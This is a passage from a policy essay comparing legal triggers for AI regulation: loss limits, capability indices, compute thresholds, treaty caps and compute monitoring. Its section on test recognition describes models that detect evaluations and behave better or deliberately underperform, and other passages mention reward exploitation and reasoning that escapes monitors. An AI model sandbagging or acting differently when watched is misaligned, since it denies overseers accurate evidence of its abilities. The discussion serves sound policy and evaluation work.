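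Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, think a third party could fairly easily prepare one dataset for all the companies. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, instead of tokens, would remove much of the remaining difference. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. A developer could change how it reduces the size of its training steps near the end of pretraining, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token. Either change could raise the measured loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite, because −ln(0) is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the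 training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

Kaplan argues that a developer has little reason to resist such manipulation of training loss, because customers pay for capable models, not for low loss. To make its capability score look worse, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

The last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make development more dangerous. Developers would have a reason to give a smaller base model much more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and one badly designed reward can cause trouble. As evidence, Kaplan compared four models that went through the same later training. Those with stronger bases did better in automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower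 scores are better: Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

Four models is a small sample, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the most likely of them to recognise that it was being tested. It may have behaved well for that reason. There is also an opposing risk, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve too, but neither company has shown which risk is greater.

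A loss limit has another drawback, which both Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues point out. Developers could keep inventing better training methods without using them in large runs. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, those methods would allow a sudden jump in capability, and in the meantime someone could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain time and give the industry a standard to improve. That is a reasonable case for a temporary agreement among a few companies that let auditors in, but a much weaker one for writing a loss figure into a statute.

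### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's capability index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which scores models and benchmarks on a single scale. If a model's capability is C and a benchmark's difficulty is D, the model's expected result is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where s describes how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Software chooses the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, examined another method, which calculates the principal component of the results. This is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.

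The formula also explains why benchmarks saturate. On a benchmark with s = 3, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores about 5 per cent, a model at that difficulty scores 50 per cent, and a model one unit above it scores 95 per cent. The next unit of progress adds less than 5 percentage points, and by then mistakes in the questions may affect scores more than differences between the models do. Testers must keep adding harder benchmarks, which take longer to write and check. In November 2026 METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

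### An index as a legal trigger

A capability trigger suits a fixed danger better than a compute threshold does, because the level of ability that makes a model dangerous stays the same when algorithms improve. More and more models would exceed that level, and the rule should cover them because they would be dangerous.

A general index measures danger only indirectly. It averages over mathematics, coding, science and other subjects, so a model could have a modest score and still be unusually good at biology. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, says that a test needs only a loose connection to the ability that matters to show that one model is better than another, but a very tight one to show that it is twice as far ahead. This makes the index more suitable for regulatory triggers, which depend only on whether a model is above or below a line, than for measuring how fast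 AI is advancing.

Even ranking becomes uncertain near the line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the law applied to models scoring 155 or more, Google could fairly argue that it didn't cover Gemini 3 Pro. The software estimates all the scores together, so adding a new benchmark can shift the scores of old models, and one of them might cross a legal line without having changed. A regulator could avoid this by fixing one version of the index for each year.

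Scores also depend on how testers run a model. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the two companies' scores are not strictly comparable. A law would have to specify the test settings, including the tools and the inference compute, and these settings would also go out of date.

The most awkward difference from a compute threshold is that nobody can test a model before it exists, and developers cannot reliably forecast the result. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* finds that pretraining performance changes predictably as models grow, but results on multiple-choice tests often do not. One reason is that these results depend on the probability the model assigns to each wrong option as well as the right one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues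 (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they found that a simple formula predicts accuracy on several popular tests from the training budget, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. However, developers change their methods between generations, which is when a regulator would most need the forecast.

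Tests done only at release would come later still. According to 机器之心, an internal Anthropic model scored 181.8 in September 2026 and another scored 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scores 179.4. So in September Anthropic already had a more capable model than any it had released by early December. A law based on capability would catch such a model before release only if it required tests during development.

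### Models that recognise a test

Regulators could use tests of specific dangers, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, instead of a general score. These tests come closest to measuring the harm that legislators care about, but the results are only useful if the model performs as well as it can. Tests often contain signs that they are artificial, such as invented company names or overly neat tasks, and capable models increasingly detect these signs. Pachocki expects this awareness to grow.

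A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do worse on a test of ability. A tester who sees a low score therefore cannot tell whether the model was unable to do the task or held back. A high score is more trustworthy, because a model without the ability can't get one unless it has found the answers. A legal trigger has to establish both when a dangerous ability is present and when it is absent, and tests are better at the first.

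Kaplan's commercial argument is also weaker here. A company would lose customers if its model became worse at programming, but few customers would notice if it became worse at designing a pathogen. Everyone benefits if training removes the ability, but if it only teaches the model to refuse or to fail, a user who can retrain the model may recover the ability. Testers can check by briefly training a copy on the task, since a model that already has the skill should improve much faster than one that lacks it. They would need access to the model's weights or the developer's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, which could give testers that access or help.

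### Using several measures

Kaplan recommends combining several measures. Training loss would give early warning, an index would measure the finished model, and separate tests would show whether the model can escape monitoring. Developers would also report how much AI was speeding up their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computation. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

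These figures would show changes that training compute and loss cannot. But outsiders would find them harder to verify, because judging how much of a project an AI did requires access to the company's internal work. Small developers could not easily afford all the tests, which is an argument for using company size to decide who must take them.

| Proposal | Cost | How outsiders can check it | When the result is known | Likely life |
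|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, with a size condition | Low | Records of chip use and company accounts | Before training | Efficiency gains cancel the tenfold reduction in about 15 months to two years |
| Company revenue or research spending | Low | Audited accounts | Each year, regardless of any one model | Several years as a guide to the frontier; about three for a fixed danger |
| Pretraining loss | Low to measure, higher to audit | A shared dataset and access to training code and data | After pretraining, though developers can forecast it | Uncertain; loss already ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order |
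| Capability tests or an index | High | Independent testers with access to the model | After training, and again when tools improve | A year or two for most benchmarks; longer for a well-defined dangerous ability |

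## A strict regime aimed at the wrong models: international compute limits as a test

Most laws with compute thresholds require reports and tests. Some proposals would instead ban training above a threshold, which would make an outdated number far more serious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty of this kind. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do so safely.

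### A treaty that caps training runs

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Nobody could add more than 10^23 operations of training to an existing model. Only runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could read the training code and data.

The main cap is a hundredth of the American 10^26 threshold and less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to allow for better algorithms.

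To enforce the caps, the treaty would require every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips to be at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At half their top 8-bit speed, they take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the approval level, and about two years to perform 10^24, the level of the ban. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore reach the approval level, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

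Better algorithms would undermine this arrangement. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored must shrink at the same rate:

16 ÷ 3^2.5 ≈ 1.

After two and a half years, inspectors would have to track individual chips. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, they would have to do so after about 19 months.

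The draft therefore also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, training it outside monitored sites, and building better AI chips. Training runs above 10^22 could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

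*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many past innovations would have fitted under various compute caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But restricting research as well is much more intrusive than counting operations. The draft cites the secrecy that American law has imposed on nuclear weapons research since 1946, but that precedent is imperfect because much of the knowledge needed to build AI is already in private hands.

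The draft also lets the head of the coalition's technical body change a cap immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Monitored runs would provide some of the evidence for such changes, since inspectors could see whether small models were improving.

A cap on new training does not restrict models that already exist. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is harder to assume now. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. If existing models can help find better algorithms, a treaty would have to control how people use them as well as limit new training.

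### Plan A and the August proposals

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes "Plan A", in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A depends on knowing where the world's AI chips are and what their owners do with them.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, the United States and China would trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would move these chips to data centres that each side could audit, agree on a limit to models' capabilities, and raise that limit together. A developer with a better algorithm would still have to follow these rules, because auditors would see training runs of any size and the limit would apply to the finished model.

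Plan A would make AI research public instead of banning it. Companies would then have less reason to race for secret methods, but hidden projects could use everything others discovered. The plan is therefore meant to get most progress from larger training runs, since algorithms are easier to copy than chips. Astral Codex Ten treats improving technology as a time limit, because the two countries could no longer trust each other once university-grade hardware could train a dangerous model.

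The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project with the missing 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the project could do as much after 3.8 years as all the world's chips could at the start. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take 2.3 years. A decade therefore looks optimistic unless algorithmic progress slows a great deal, although matching that capacity is not the same as building superintelligence.

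In August 2026 the group offered proposals that the United States could adopt alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls them tentative and says they took about a week to work out.

| Proposal | What officials would measure | How it copes with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving models | Whether companies use chips for anything except serving customers | Stops nearly all training and experiments |
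| Minimum shares of computation, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety work | How a company divides all its computation | Officials test capabilities and adjust the shares |
| Limit on the models that may do AI research | The model's age, perhaps at least nine months | Delays the help that each new model gives to research |
| Maximum risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month | The judgement of outside assessors | Assessors take new methods into account |

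Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best of these in principle. It is also the hardest to carry out, and because it depends on judgement, a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it more easily.

### An illustration from 2027 to 2030

None of the August proposals depends on the number of operations in a single training run. A licensing system that did could cover the wrong models even if officials enforced it perfectly. The example below is an illustration, not a forecast, and its assumptions favour the regulator:

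- From January 2027, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations needs a licence. The regulator has all the staff it needs, and nobody cheats.
- The threshold is exactly right at first. With the best methods of January 2027, a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations.
- The same level of capability remains dangerous, and nobody changes the threshold before 2030.
- The best methods become either three or six times as efficient each year.

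Three companies each train one model every January. The leader has the best methods. It uses 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027 but only 8 × 10^25 in later years, because it puts its additional chips into experiments. The follower's methods are two years old, so it compensates with runs of 3 × 10^26 operations. The start-up's methods are one year old, and it can afford only 10^25 operations.

To compare the models, multiply the operations in each run by

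r^t,

where r is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the age of the methods counted from January 2027, with a minus sign for older ones. This gives the computation that the same model would have needed with the best methods of January 2027. The table shows the results in units of 10^26, so a model is dangerous if it scores 1 or more. The first figure in each cell assumes threefold gains and the second sixfold gains.

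| January | Leader | Follower | Start-up | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 / 2 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.03 / 0.02 | Leader and follower |
| 2028 | 2.4 / 4.8 | 1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | Follower |
| 2029 | 7.2 / 29 | 3 / 3 | 0.3 / 0.6 | Follower |
| 2030 | 22 / 173 | 9 / 18 | 0.9 / 3.6 | Follower |

In 2027 the regulator licenses the only dangerous model and a harmless one. In 2028 the leader builds a better model than the one it had to license a year earlier, but doesn't need a licence for it. If gains are sixfold, the only model the regulator still examines is harmless.

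By 2029 the follower's model is dangerous too, so licensing it serves a purpose. But the leader's unlicensed model is more capable than the follower's, by the equivalent of 2.4 or nearly 10 times as much computation. In January 2030 the start-up also has a dangerous model if gains are sixfold, and nearly has one if they are threefold.

By then a developer with the best methods needs only 3.7 × 10^24 or 4.6 × 10^23 operations to reach the dangerous level. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million in 2027 and the price halves every two years, the cost of a dangerous model falls to about $900,000 or $115,000.

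None of this would appear in the regulator's records. They would show that every licensed company complies, that inspectors have found no unlicensed run above the threshold, and that applications have fallen from two a year to one, which a minister could easily mistake for success.

The example assumes the same yearly gain for every company. If new methods help large runs more than small ones, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the start-up will become dangerous later than the table shows. The result for the leader depends more on its decision to keep its runs below the threshold.

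### What would prevent this outcome

The leader might train much larger models. If it increased the size of its runs fivefold each year, matching the past growth of the largest runs, it would use 2.5 × 10^28 operations in January 2030 and need a licence every year. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly thought that runs of 2 × 10^29 were possible by 2030, and that a regulator could therefore concentrate on a handful of very large companies. He also expected the threshold to rise over time, and conceded that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

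The evidence for continued growth is mixed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train, based on what 200,000 H100s could do in three months at 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed. Anthropic's December disclosure gives reason to distrust such estimates, though Mythos may be one of the exceptions. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the leading company's training runs grew at that rate, they would reach 3.5 × 10^27 operations by 2030, far above the threshold. But companies may prefer to use the new chips to run experiments or serve customers.

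Larger training runs would keep the leader under supervision but make no difference to the start-up. To cover the start-up, the regulator would have to lower the threshold every year and know how quickly methods were improving. If it cut the threshold threefold each year while efficiency grew sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high by January 2030. Lowering the threshold would also mean licensing far more companies, and most laws make such changes slow.

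Governments can also act against particular models without a threshold. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

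In the example, officials with this power could stop the leader's model no matter how few operations it took to train. They would be less likely to stop the start-up's model, because they would first have to learn that it was dangerous. Companies also could not work out their duties in advance. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. So outsiders had little way to judge whether the administration treated companies alike.

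### Do smaller training runs defeat compute agreements?

The day after Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, the LessWrong user backslashN called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying computation. Making algorithms public under Plan A is safe only if governments monitor every cluster large enough to build a dangerous model with them. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, an unmonitored cluster may soon be large enough to build one.

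Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic trained the first version of Fable with 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching that model would still take 10^26 operations. Both inputs are guesses, and another threefold gain would reduce the figure to about 3 × 10^25. Another participant concluded only that hidden projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

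The number of chips provides a better reply. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. To complete 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of that speed, a developer needs

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Inspectors could therefore probably still detect a run of 10^26 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same capability would need about 1,200 chips after three years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would need about 150. Agreements based on compute could still work despite the December disclosure, but they may have only a few years unless algorithmic progress slows.

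The disclosure also affects the proposals differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban both a run of 7 × 10^25 operations and one of 10^27, because both are far above its cap. The argument is most damaging to a rule that monitors only runs above 10^26, which would miss the smaller run.

### Monitoring total computing capacity

A regulator could instead monitor all the computation a company uses. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for monitoring hardware because frontier AI needs a great deal of computation and large-scale development is detectable. Both reasons can still apply to a company that keeps each finished model small but runs thousands of experiments.

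Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computation and that independent auditors check the figures. Their sample company uses 64 per cent for research into more capable models and 19 per cent for serving customers. Governments could then limit the research share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system.

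In the illustration, such disclosure would reveal the leader's experiments even after its models no longer needed a licence. Limiting those experiments might also slow the efficiency gains that make a fixed threshold go out of date. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* projects that by 2028 a typical compute-intensive innovation could take 10^24 operations, and typical hardware for such work could equal about 1,000 H100s. Caps near those levels might therefore slow progress, although caps alone would have done little in the past.

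Auditors can count a company's total computing capacity more easily than they can judge which of its work makes models more capable, partly because companies can train models on some of the output they produce for customers. The start-up may also be too small to monitor. At the speed assumed above, its run of 10^25 operations needs only about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, and it could rent those chips from several suppliers.

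Some of the technology for these checks does not exist yet. Belfield describes a method in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and developing ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computation independently. Astral Codex Ten expects that preparing the monitoring equipment for Plan A will take one or two years.

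### Signs to watch for

Several observations would help to show which of these outcomes is happening.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The most capable new models all take more than 10^26 operations, and the largest runs keep growing | A fixed threshold still covers the frontier |
| Companies' total computation grows quickly but their best models stay below 10^26 | The leader's path in the illustration |
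| Developers repeat an older model's results with a third or a sixth of the computation each year | Fixed dangers are falling below the threshold, at the slower or faster rate |
| California or the European Union changes its number soon after evidence that it is outdated | Regulators can revise in time |
| Governments delay or withdraw named models without publishing criteria | Discretion is replacing the threshold |
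| A serious incident involves a model below the threshold | The exemption covers models that can do harm |

Outsiders can observe new laws and withdrawn models, but they depend on companies for most figures about computation. Even evaluators with unusual access may be unable to publish what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what Anthropic had removed.
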